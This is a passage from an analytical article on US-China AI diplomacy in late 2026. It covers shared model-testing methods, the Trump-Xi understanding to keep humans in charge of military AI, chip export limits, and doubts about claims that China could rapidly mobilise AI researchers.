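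On 10 November Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to keep competing. The same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had spoken "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). If a later agreement tied limits to what models can do, shared testing methods would help both sides measure that in the same way.

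Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not start major military actions on its own. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, so the new understanding extends an old one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor the new understanding. Even if it were perfectly enforced, it would restrict only how armies use AI, and developers could still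 build stronger models.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. The meeting would be an obvious occasion to explain the joint guardrails.

### How much the mobilisation argument counts in practice

American officials have not publicly refused a pause on the ground that China could assign tens of thousands of researchers to AI within weeks. Trump talks about keeping the lead, Johnson about losing an edge and Vance about a long-term race. Their arguments depend only on China continuing at its present speed, so refuting the claim about a surge would do little to weaken them.

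Washington's measures mostly concern chips. New limits on renting compute abroad took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", though he conceded that China would make its own if America sold it none. His government has also tightened visa rules, although it would have a strong reason to attract and keep Chinese researchers if it were seriously worried about the size of China's research workforce.

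China's complaints are also mainly about chips. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the November limits broke an understanding between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The article cites an Institute for Progress forecast from before the limits that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Beijing has held back so far, and on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own export curbs on gallium and other minerals.

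Officials may worry privately that a rival could mobilise researchers quickly, and intelligence agencies would not publish their estimates of such a surge. Beijing's limits on travel by some researchers are weak evidence that it plans a surge, because they keep researchers in the country without adding any.
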